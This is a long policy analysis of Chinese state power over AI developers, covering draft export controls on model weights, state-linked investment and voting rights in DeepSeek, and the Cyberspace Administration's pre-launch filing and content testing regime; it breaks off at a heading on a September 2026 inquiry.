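Accounts of the main test for large models differ. Bloomberg described a single test that requires a model to have been trained on "important data" and either to have at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned values that make up its weights) or to rank in the world's top ten. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, ChinaTalk and Akin each describe two separate entries, one covering models trained on important data, whatever their size, and another covering the core technology of any model that meets one of three tests, whatever its training data. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, also treats size and capability as alternatives.

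The draft very probably has separate entries, because the law firm and ChinaTalk give details of the Chinese text that are inconsistent with Bloomberg's version. Separate entries make the draft considerably broader, since a developer could not avoid the controls just by keeping sensitive data out of training.

| Test (any one is enough) | Proposed threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
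|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | At least 10^26 floating-point operations | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Rank | Global top ten on performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures | Uncertain, as there is no designated ranking body |

The first two columns follow ChinaTalk's reading of the draft, and the model figures are Epoch AI's estimates as ChinaTalk reports them. The computing threshold matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which California later adopted in its frontier AI law. The threshold has little effect in China for now because developers there are short of advanced chips.

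The size threshold matters more because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts. These models have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each piece of text. This saves computing, so a model can be large and capable without coming near 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek and Z.ai both have models near or above 1 trillion parameters and could pass 2 trillion with their next releases. But developers choose the parameter count, so they could keep a model just under the limit.

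The ranking test gives officials the most room for judgement. Usage counts as well as quality, so a cheap model that is popular abroad could qualify even if several others outperform it. Testing organisations also rank models differently. Akin says the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model could need a licence when it is new but not a few months later, after competitors have overtaken it.

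Meeting any of these tests would bring the finished weights under control, along with key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making models train or run more efficiently. Open-weight releases include the weights but leave out most of the rest, so a developer like DeepSeek still has secrets to protect.

The separate entry on training data has exceptions. China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the entry does not cover a model if the important data was lawfully available to the public. A model is also exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer meets several other conditions, including that the model's outputs do not reproduce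 the data. A general chatbot trained mainly on web pages is more likely to qualify for an exception than a specialised model trained on records from a power grid.

### When a model leaves China

In published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry explained what would count as an export. This depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. A foreign customer who types a question into a Chinese chatbot receives an answer but not the technology that produced it. Access through apps, websites and programming interfaces (which let a customer's software send requests to a model) would therefore remain uncontrolled even when the model is restricted.

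Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export. The developer could get an automatic licence if the risks are "relatively controllable", for example when it runs the model in its own overseas cloud. The ministry describes this procedure as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". Open-source releases, joint research using overseas resources and chip production at foreign factories would get the same treatment. The controls would not cover anything already public through an open release or an academic paper.

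These controls will not apply until the final catalogue is issued, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on 16 October, the day the ministries published the draft. A company must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports it had begun but not completed. The company decides whether its technology is on the list. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that exporters must identify the recipient and destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal.

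Four events require registration: a transfer of ownership abroad, a licence for someone abroad to use technology from inside China, a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller under a foreign entity, and anything else the ministry specifies later. ChinaTalk says the third category "effectively codifies the Manus case", because it would let officials handle a similar sale under export law rather than investment law. The list also covers Manus's kind of technology if it meets the draft's performance thresholds for agents. A minority investment that leaves control in Chinese hands would not fall into the third category.

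ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration system. It thinks officials are collecting information to decide what to license. The registration form supports this, since it requires companies to describe exports made without a contract, which could include putting a model online for free.

### One model, three kinds of customer

Suppose the draft has become law unchanged, and Moonshot finishes a new model with 3 trillion parameters, trained in China on public data. The model is over the size threshold, so its weights are restricted technology.

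Moonshot first considers releasing the weights openly. The exemption for public technology does not apply until the weights are public, so the company would presumably need an automatic licence to upload them. Once they are online, the exemption covers them, and a foreign bank could download the model and install it on its own servers without anyone needing to ask the Commerce Ministry. The training code and any checkpoints that Moonshot kept private would still be restricted.

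If Moonshot keeps the weights and sells access instead, it needs no export licence as long as the model runs on servers in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the exclusion covers only the service, so a company that also sent controlled technical documents to a customer would have to check those separately. Chinese data rules and the laws of the customer's country would still apply. If Moonshot copied the model to its own data centre in Malaysia to speed up the service, that would be an export, but it might qualify for an automatic licence. It is less clear whether a copy on machines rented from Amazon would qualify, because the ministry's example of a controllable risk is a cloud that the developer owns.

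A foreign competitor could still gain a good deal from online access by paying for the service, collecting a large number of answers and training its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The proposed exclusion leaves this route open, presumably because closing it would mean giving up most foreign customers.

The third customer is a foreign bank that wants a private copy of an unreleased Moonshot model on its own servers. The draft controls this case most tightly, and Moonshot would need an ordinary licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that this applies even if Moonshot keeps the intellectual property, because the bank would gain the ability to run the model itself. Under China's existing regulations on technology imports and exports, officials have 30 working days to decide on the preliminary document required before negotiations. The licence can take another 15 working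 days after the contract is signed. Skipping these steps could also expose Moonshot's staff to an exit ban under Order No. 841.

A small version of the model for the bank's phones or laptops might avoid all this, because the ministry also excludes lightweight models that run on a user's device. The ministry has not published a definition of "lightweight", and the law firm advises companies not to rely on the label.

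Under the draft rules, Moonshot could release its model openly worldwide more easily than it could sell a copy to a single bank. This makes more sense if officials want developers abroad to adopt Chinese models as their standard choice, while preventing companies from selling private know-how to foreign buyers, than if they want to keep technology in China. The final rules could still change this by requiring an ordinary licence for open releases of the largest models.

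### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new procedure. The Business Times ran Bloomberg's report as *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), but "approval" is too strong, because the temporary rule requires only registration. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the Chinese post said that the two companies had smoothly completed registration formalities (登记手续) and had then finished open-sourcing their technology and licensing it for use overseas.

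*China won't stop its AI from going global* points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the announcement. The change was that DeepSeek now reported a transfer to the ministry before making it.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered even though, according to ChinaTalk, no DeepSeek model exceeds 2 trillion parameters, MiniMax is not among the developers whose models pass the size test, and no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold. Unless they registered unreleased models or some other listed technology, the two companies either considered themselves close enough to a global top ten or registered to be safe. Both explanations suggest that the duty to register applies more widely in practice than the size threshold alone would imply. The registrations also suggest that officials expect companies to report open releases, although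 the four registration events do not explicitly include free downloads.

There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December 2026, after the consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which went online on 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal. This is weak evidence, because the law firm seems to have written the note while the consultation was open. But a delay would be normal, since the ministries' December 2022 proposal took a year to become final and their January 2025 proposal took about six months. If this one takes as long, companies could spend much of 2027 under a registration system that officials introduced as temporary.

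### A gate the state can shut

Chinese officials describe the revision as routine. The Commerce Ministry says it has updated the catalogue several times since 2001, that it consulted the main companies, and that the vast majority of AI technology will remain free to export. Under the draft, exports subject to eased controls could "proceed upon registration", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The account that announced the two registrations also contrasted China's approach with American export bans, a fair contrast where online access is concerned. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its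 most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restrictions. The Chinese draft does not restrict foreign users.

This is a mostly fair description of late 2026. Two developers registered within a week, nobody has reported a refusal, and companies can still sell online services abroad. The evidence that registration went smoothly would be stronger if a developer had described how long it took and what officials asked.

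Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" and pointed out that China has a growing edge in all three of the industries it covers. The catalogue's recent history supports him, because for the past few years, according to ChinaTalk, it has mainly listed technologies such as rare-earth processing, where China dominates world production and can use that position as leverage. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, welcomes the new list and similarly argues that China, which used to worry about being cut off from foreign technology, now has assets of its own to guard and bargain with.

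The legal change is also larger than the easy registrations make it seem. A company that registers an export is only reporting it. Once the final catalogue lists a model's core technology, the company will need a licence, and officials still have to grant even an automatic one. They could later narrow the automatic route without changing the rest of the catalogue, and the ministry has already said it will adjust the list as technology develops. On the scale from restriction to command, exporting the most advanced weights would move from free choice to approval.

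On this reading, the draft would let officials block model exports without requiring them to do so. Through registration, they would learn which models are about to leave China and who is receiving them, and the licence requirement would give them a lawful way to stop an export. They would have no such power over a developer's research or staffing. They would also have to block a model before its release, because copies already online cannot be recalled and the exemption for public technology would protect anyone who shared them. ChinaTalk suggests that this gives developers a reason to release their largest models before the final rules are issued.

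The draft also covers only technology that moves out of China, so a company might avoid it by training a model abroad. Chinese developers that build their own computing centres overseas are even among those promised automatic licences. But the people and methods would still mostly come from China, so officials could use the staff clause in the outbound investment rules and the travel restrictions.

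Alibaba may provide the first serious test of the automatic licence. In September 2026 it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the proposed threshold. If it releases the weights soon after training, the licence will have worked as promised. If it offers only online access, outsiders will have trouble telling whether an official blocked the release, because Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed for commercial reasons and neither the company nor the government would have to disclose a refusal.

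## State money and voting rights in AI developers

Chinese state investors have bought stakes in several AI developers. As a shareholder, the state can influence a company from within, as well as from outside through travel approval and export licences. DeepSeek is the best-documented case. It had no outside shareholders until June 2026, but by November state-linked investors had put in nearly 30 billion yuan for about 5% of the company, almost all of it without voting rights.

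### Who the state investors are

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, has financed Chinese chipmakers since 2014. It has invested in SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and YMTC, which makes memory chips. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, or National AI Fund, dates from early 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan to invest.

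Press reports often confuse the National AI Fund with the chip fund known as the Big Fund, partly because the two are related. The National AI Fund has two parents, the Shanghai fund manager Guozhi and the third phase of the Big Fund, according to the ciw.news newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. Some of the Big Fund's money has therefore reached DeepSeek, but the shareholder on the company register is the National AI Fund.

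State-owned companies also invest on their own account. China Mobile and China Telecom run phone networks and data centres, and they answer to the commission that supervises the central government's industrial companies. The brokerages CITIC Securities and CICC and the insurer China Life are among the state's financial holdings. Each company has its own business to run and returns to earn, so their shares don't form a single block that one official controls.

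City and provincial governments have their own funds, which generally invest to bring jobs, offices and computing centres to their area. These funds matter much more to Zhipu than to DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had long refused outside capital and funded the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, he changed his mind because he wanted to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits. Several well-known researchers had left for competitors, and share options are more effective at keeping staff when outside investors have priced the shares.

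Liang first strengthened his own position. In April 2026 DeepSeek's registered capital (the amount shareholders commit to contribute, which determines their percentage stakes) rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang took up the whole increase, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. With his indirect holdings, he had 84.29% of the economic benefit and 100% of the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

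In May, reports said a state fund would lead DeepSeek's funding round, but they disagreed about which one. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) refers to speculation about the Big Fund, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said the National AI Fund had at some point planned to lead. Since one fund is a parent of the other, both accounts may describe the same plan.

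Neither of them led the round in the end. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June, of which Liang supplied about 20 billion. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, with smaller amounts from JD.com, NetEase and several investment firms. The National AI Fund invested about $150 million (roughly 1 billion yuan). Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, which carries the Journal's report, describes the fund's investment as "significantly scaled down" from the original plans. The sources did not explain why the fund ended up with such a small share.

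In an unusual arrangement, Tencent and the other commercial investors put their money into a limited partnership, which then bought the shares in DeepSeek. In a limited partnership, one member (the general partner) runs the business while the others contribute money and share the profits. Liang owns 99% of the general partner, a small consulting firm, so he decides how to vote the shares that the investors paid for.

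These investors also agreed not to sell for five years. In return they got priority access to financial information and the right to invest early in later rounds, but they did not expect board seats, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣*. Only the National AI Fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information. Reuters could not verify the terms at the time.

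The company register has since confirmed the outline. On 14 July DeepSeek registered two new shareholders, the partnership with 8.52% and the National AI Fund with 0.28%. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), Tencent holds a little over a third of the partnership, and a fund run by the investment firm Monolith holds 9.7% of it.

A filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage manufacturer, provides an independent check on the register. Korrun had a small investment in Monolith's fund and, as a listed company, had to disclose it. It reported that the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company. The register shows almost exactly the same stake, since Monolith holds 9.7% of the partnership that owns 8.52% of DeepSeek. Neither document gives the voting terms.

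Liang seems to have invested on different terms from the outside investors. They contributed about 31 billion yuan, which at a valuation of 351 billion should buy 8.8%, the combined stake of the partnership and the National AI Fund. Liang's 20 billion therefore doesn't seem to have bought him any new shares in July. He may have been paying for the shares he subscribed for in April, or he may have added the money without taking shares for it.

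### The second round

DeepSeek went back to investors in July, weeks after finishing the first round, and planned to raise up to 50 billion yuan. By mid-October the size of the new round had doubled in about two weeks, while the valuation before the new money stayed at around 500 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. The final amount was reportedly 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion.

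State-linked investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's latest round, compared with 2% in June. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, both new investors, put in 8 billion yuan each. Tencent and CATL remained the largest backers, with 10 billion yuan each. The Information obtained these details for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 聯合新聞網 relayed the figures in *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

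DeepSeek registered the new shareholder on 17 November. It was another limited partnership with the same general partner, Liang's consulting firm, and it had 31 outside members. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that these members have no votes either. So although the central government owns China Mobile, the company has no vote, just like Tencent.

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), a report for the STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper, gives the most detailed account of the negotiations. DeepSeek vetted the proposed investors and rejected at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Some investors asked for better terms but were told there was essentially nothing to negotiate, and they received little information about the company. Some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred them from this kind of structure.

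If that is right, DeepSeek gave up state money rather than change its terms. The account relies on unnamed people close to the deal, some of whom may have reason to make DeepSeek look powerful. But the register supports the main point, since every state-owned company that invested is listed in Liang's partnership.

### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

The second round raised DeepSeek's registered capital from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, an increase of 21.1%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. The new investors own less than 21.1% of the company, because their shares count towards the new total.

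| Stake | Calculation | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Fund after the first round | 0.98bn ÷ 351bn yuan | 0.28% |
| All new shares in the second round | 3.471m ÷ 19.919m yuan | 17.4% |
| State-linked investors' part of those shares | 27% × 17.4% | 4.7% |
| National AI Fund after dilution by the second round | 0.28% ÷ 1.211 | 0.23% |
| All state-linked investors after both rounds | 4.7% + 0.23% | About 4.9% |

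The table's figures depend on three assumptions: everyone in the second round paid the same price, each yuan of registered capital carries the same economic rights, and the National AI Fund bought nothing more in that round. The price assumption seems sound. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 605 billion yuan for the whole company. That matches the reported 500 billion valuation plus the 105.5 billion raised. Press reports give slightly higher figures of 615.5 billion or, in 經濟通通訊社's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元*, 607.8 billion, but the difference hardly affects the state's percentage.

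The assumption about the National AI Fund is weaker. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) gives the partnership's subscription as 3.439 million yuan, slightly less than the total increase in registered capital. The difference is equivalent to 0.16% of DeepSeek. At the price Tencent paid, that stake would have cost about 0.98 billion yuan, the same amount that the National AI Fund invested in June. The fund may have bought a second direct stake, which would leave it with about 0.39%. No such purchase has been reported, and the matching amounts could be a coincidence.

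The 27% figure depends on which investors count as the state. The register lists CITIC Securities, China Mobile, China Telecom, a fund linked to China Life and two linked to CICC, which together hold 24.9% of the second partnership. Including a fund linked to SMIC, which has large state shareholders, brings the total to 26.5%. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several large state banks also held tiny indirect stakes after the first round through the National Green Development Fund. But China Mobile and CITIC Securities have private shareholders too, so not all of their money is the state's. A range of 4% to 6% would cover most reasonable ways of counting.

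If votes follow registered capital, Liang controls more than 99% of DeepSeek's votes, and the National AI Fund holds the rest. His economic stake is smaller because he has sold a good part of the company's future profits. One market estimate puts that stake at about 67% after the second round.

### What a small stake can do

The National AI Fund holds a quarter of one per cent of the votes in DeepSeek, too few to block any decision. Under China's Company Law, a limited liability company such as DeepSeek needs two-thirds of the votes to change its articles, capital or legal form. A shareholder therefore needs more than a third of the votes to block such a change, which is over a hundred times the fund's present stake.

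The same law lets direct shareholders inspect the company's articles, the minutes of shareholder meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and they can ask to see the accounts. The National AI Fund could therefore learn how much DeepSeek spends on chips and what its board has decided. These rights do not extend to model weights or training code. Investors in the partnerships are not direct shareholders and have to rely on their contracts for information.

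A private agreement could give the fund more control than its shares alone provide. Shareholders' agreements often give small investors a veto over certain decisions or the right to appoint a director, and a company can also write such rights into its articles of association. The reporting behind ciw.news's article on DeepSeek mentions only a direct investment with voting rights and no lock-up. From this, the newsletter infers that the fund has an "outside seat" and that state governance of DeepSeek now covers its research plans, licensing and foreign deals. No public document shows a seat or a veto.

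DeepSeek filed new articles of association on 24 November, the same day it registered another change of investors, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*. The report doesn't include the articles' terms, so they could still give the National AI Fund a special right.

Officials get much more leverage from DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai than from the state's shares in the company. The Shanghai exchange has to review DeepSeek's application to join the STAR Market, its board for technology companies, and the securities regulator has to register the offering. Either can delay the listing, whether or not the state owns shares.

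State shareholders could still be useful to both the company and the government. CITIC Securities is preparing the listing and has put 8 billion yuan into the company, so it has good reason to want the offering to succeed. It also has good channels to regulators and could pass their concerns to the company before anyone issues an order. This would be window guidance delivered by a shareholder, and outsiders would probably never see it.

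The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom also have influence because they own large data centres, and DeepSeek needs computing power, which American export rules have made scarce in China. A supplier that is also a shareholder can favour a company when capacity is short. Nobody has reported that either company has used this influence to ask for changes to DeepSeek's research, and 杨 found that most corporate investors were interested in business cooperation. Many also said they invested partly to support Chinese AI models, as one would expect from companies that want to please the government.

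### How the golden shares differ

The National AI Fund's stake lacks features of the state's earlier stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba. It is sometimes called a golden share because it is small, state-owned and carries a vote.

| | ByteDance | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| State investor | Company part-owned by the Cyberspace Administration's fund | The Cyberspace Administration's fund | National AI Fund |
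| Date | April 2021 | January 2023 | June 2026 |
| Stake | 1% of the main Chinese company | 1% of a Guangzhou media subsidiary | 0.28% of the main company |
| Board | One of three directors | One director | No seat reported |
| Apparent purpose | Oversight of content | Oversight of content | Backing a leading AI developer |

At ByteDance, the state investor's director was Wu Shugang, who had worked at the Cyberspace Administration. One director out of three cannot outvote the others, but he attends the meetings, sees the papers and can object before the company decides. This influence depends little on the size of the state investor's stake. There is no public evidence of a similar arrangement at DeepSeek.

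ciw.news itself points out that direct equity with a vote is what an investor would get in an ordinary venture round. The National AI Fund looks privileged because all the other investors gave up something normal. It would be fairer to call the stake an ordinary share in a company where nobody else has one.

The Cyberspace Administration can regulate the companies its fund buys into, whereas the National AI Fund exists to finance AI and has no regulatory powers over DeepSeek. The National AI Fund's managers could pass information to the ministries, but if they disagreed with DeepSeek, someone else would have to issue any order. On the public record, neither kind of stake lets the state direct a developer's research.

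### State money in other developers

Zhipu has taken state money much more willingly than DeepSeek. In March 2025 alone, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu backed it. A city that also buys Zhipu's software can threaten to stop buying it. But the money came from several local governments that compete for AI companies, so it does not give Beijing a single channel of control, and Zhipu's other shareholders can also vote. MiniMax listed with far less state money, so a Chinese developer does not seem to need much of it to go public.

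Other founders would struggle to get DeepSeek's terms. Liang could pay for two-fifths of his first round himself and could credibly turn down any other investor. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had already sold stakes in five rounds and has no comparable fortune, as ciw.news points out. If state funds offered him money in exchange for a board seat, he would find it harder to refuse. DeepSeek's deal is therefore weak evidence of what state investors can obtain from a company that needs their money.

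### A lever for the state or a shield for the founder

Two interpretations of the DeepSeek deals have circulated since June. One, from ciw.news, argues that Beijing bought leverage over the company. The National AI Fund is the only outside investor with a vote, and commercial partners now have to consider the government as well as Liang. Foreign regulators can also cite the stake as evidence that DeepSeek is close to the state. The last point is reasonable regardless of what the fund can do with its shares, because a foreign government deciding whether to allow DeepSeek's products may care more about who the shareholders are than about how much they own.

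The other interpretation is that Liang took state money and kept control. Jiang's sources said that leading the first round himself would let him keep steering DeepSeek towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. He told investors that the company was interested only in what would make its models more intelligent. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) describes a structure that shields the company from investors' demands for quick profits. It also says that Liang offered a way to vote only to the national fund, and that DeepSeek has never officially confirmed the terms.

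The second interpretation fits the evidence better. If the state had wanted to control DeepSeek through its shares, it probably wouldn't have let its fund go from possible lead investor to a 0.28% stake. It would also have had little reason to put China Mobile's 8 billion yuan into a partnership where Liang casts the votes. State investors supplied more than a quarter of the second round but apparently got no more say than other investors, such as a phone maker and a travel website.

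Liang imposed the partnership on Tencent, which invested ten times as much as the National AI Fund, but exempted the fund. Either the fund insisted on the exception or he thought it wise to offer it. Both possibilities suggest that he treats the central government differently from other investors, and he may listen to its views even without a vote. The fund can also buy more shares later, starting from a position that no other outsider has.

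But officials already have stronger ways to pressure DeepSeek. They can refuse its researchers permission to travel and, if the proposed catalogue becomes final, withhold an export licence for its largest models. A 0.28% vote adds little to these powers beyond letting the state see the company's accounts. The state may have invested mainly to support the company and to be seen doing so, while Liang gained a shareholder whose presence could reassure chip suppliers and regulators.

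DeepSeek reportedly plans to begin the process of listing in Shanghai before the end of 2026. Its prospectus would have to describe shareholders' rights and any special voting arrangements, which should settle much of the uncertainty about the state's voting power. If the National AI Fund can veto a change of research direction or appoint a director, the case that the state can use its stake to influence DeepSeek would be much stronger.

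## Regulators' power over model releases, data and chip purchases

Liang Wenfeng controls more than 99% of DeepSeek's votes, but he can't release a new chatbot to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration accepts a filing. The same regulator polices how AI companies handle user data, and in September 2026 it reportedly sent officials to question staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials have also pressured developers over which chips they buy, which comes closer to telling them how to do their research.

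### From a finished model to a public launch

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven agencies, set the basic rules for anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. An earlier draft required a security assessment of every such service. The final text requires one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to the Library of Congress (2023). In practice, though, officials apply that description to nearly all public chatbots and image generators.

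The measures give little detail about how the assessment works. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, pieced the process together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company starts with an ordinary algorithm filing, a procedure that dates from 2022 and is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then goes through a second, much harder filing for large models.

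For the second filing, the company submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts on the unreleased model. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, test the model. If they don't like its answers, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

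The national office of the Cyberspace Administration completes the filing, but it is less clear who makes the decision. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said these offices only forwarded the documents to Beijing. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model follows a simpler process, registering with the local office and displaying the model's name and filing number to users.

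### What the testers look for

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives the fullest public account of the tests. It has been in force since November 2025 and lists 31 risks. The first eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and spreading false information. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical advice.

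A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and update it every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers also filter what users type and what the model returns.

The standard also calls for two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't satisfy the testers just by making its chatbot decline everything political. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

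Some of the requirements apply to training. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and it must treat the safety of a model's output as one of its main measures of quality during training. These rules affect how developers build a model, but a company can meet them whatever abilities it wants the model to have. The tests mostly concern what the model says, and none of the 31 risks is a separate category for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or automating AI research.

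The organisations that drafted the standard include the developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The American research centre that translated the standard doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and updating their models so often.

### A filing that works like a licence

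Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by not accepting registrations until they were satisfied with the model.

Sheehan's description fits the evidence from 2024 better, because officials tested models before launch and could keep them offline. A company whose model falls short revises it and tries again, without formally failing. Because the regulator publishes only successful filings, outsiders can't see which companies are still trying to pass. On the scale from restriction to command, this power counts as approval of a product.

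The process seems to have become quicker or simpler since then. In August 2024 the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China promised to streamline it and reduce companies' costs. The agency's latest count, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
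| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earlier figures come from MLex, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The regulator accepted almost 500 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 238 in all of 2024. ABC Color notes that these figures count services rather than models or companies, since one developer can file several services.

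Filing doesn't appear to hold the leading developers back much. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese companies released 16 models in one month of 2026. This is only rough evidence, because some of those releases may have been downloadable models or updates that didn't need a full new filing.

### What officials have added since 2023

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing capacity and to monitoring risks more closely, but it doesn't add another step before launch. It also raises the maximum fines, which matters for developers because the 2023 measures rely on this law and others for their penalties.

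Rules on human-like AI services, meaning chatbots that imitate a person's character and manner, have had a more visible effect. The Cyberspace Administration was preparing them in late 2025, according to *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird. They took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the human-like agents that users had customised. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was a human-like service.

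The filing system has also spread to AI that runs on phones. In September the regulator accepted three such services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026). Content rules still apply to models that run on phones, because the national standard requires the makers of these services to send new keyword lists to the device whenever it is online.

Officials have also expanded their published advice. In September 2026 TC260, the standards committee that the Cyberspace Administration oversees, issued a third version of its AI safety framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework identifies risks and recommends ways to address them.

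### What a developer can do without filing

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. So DeepSeek could train a model far stronger than anything on the market, use it to write code for the next one and never submit it for testing. Academic laboratories also use this exemption. The news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, including 60 developed by research institutions, and Bit Wise suggests that some of these institutions never meant to put their models online.

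The distinction between public and private use is unclear for products sold to businesses. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes asked for filings even for products sold only to corporate customers. Services offered solely abroad fall outside the measures, so a company can launch overseas while it waits for approval at home. The measures also don't specify whether posting a model's weights for download counts as offering a service, though releasing weights worldwide does involve separate export registration with the Commerce Ministry.

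The Cyberspace Administration's power therefore depends on how much a developer wants to serve Chinese consumers. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, so ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot is a mass-market product, would lose a lot if the regulator withheld acceptance. A company that relies mainly on foreign customers or open releases would lose less.

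Once a service is public, officials can see much more of the developer's work. Article 19 requires providers to explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical help. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, retrain the model and report the problem. Officials can order corrections, and can suspend the service if the case is serious or the company refuses. These inspection powers are strong, but they apply to a service and whether it is legal, and don't give officials a say in which model the company builds next.

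### The September 2026 inquiry

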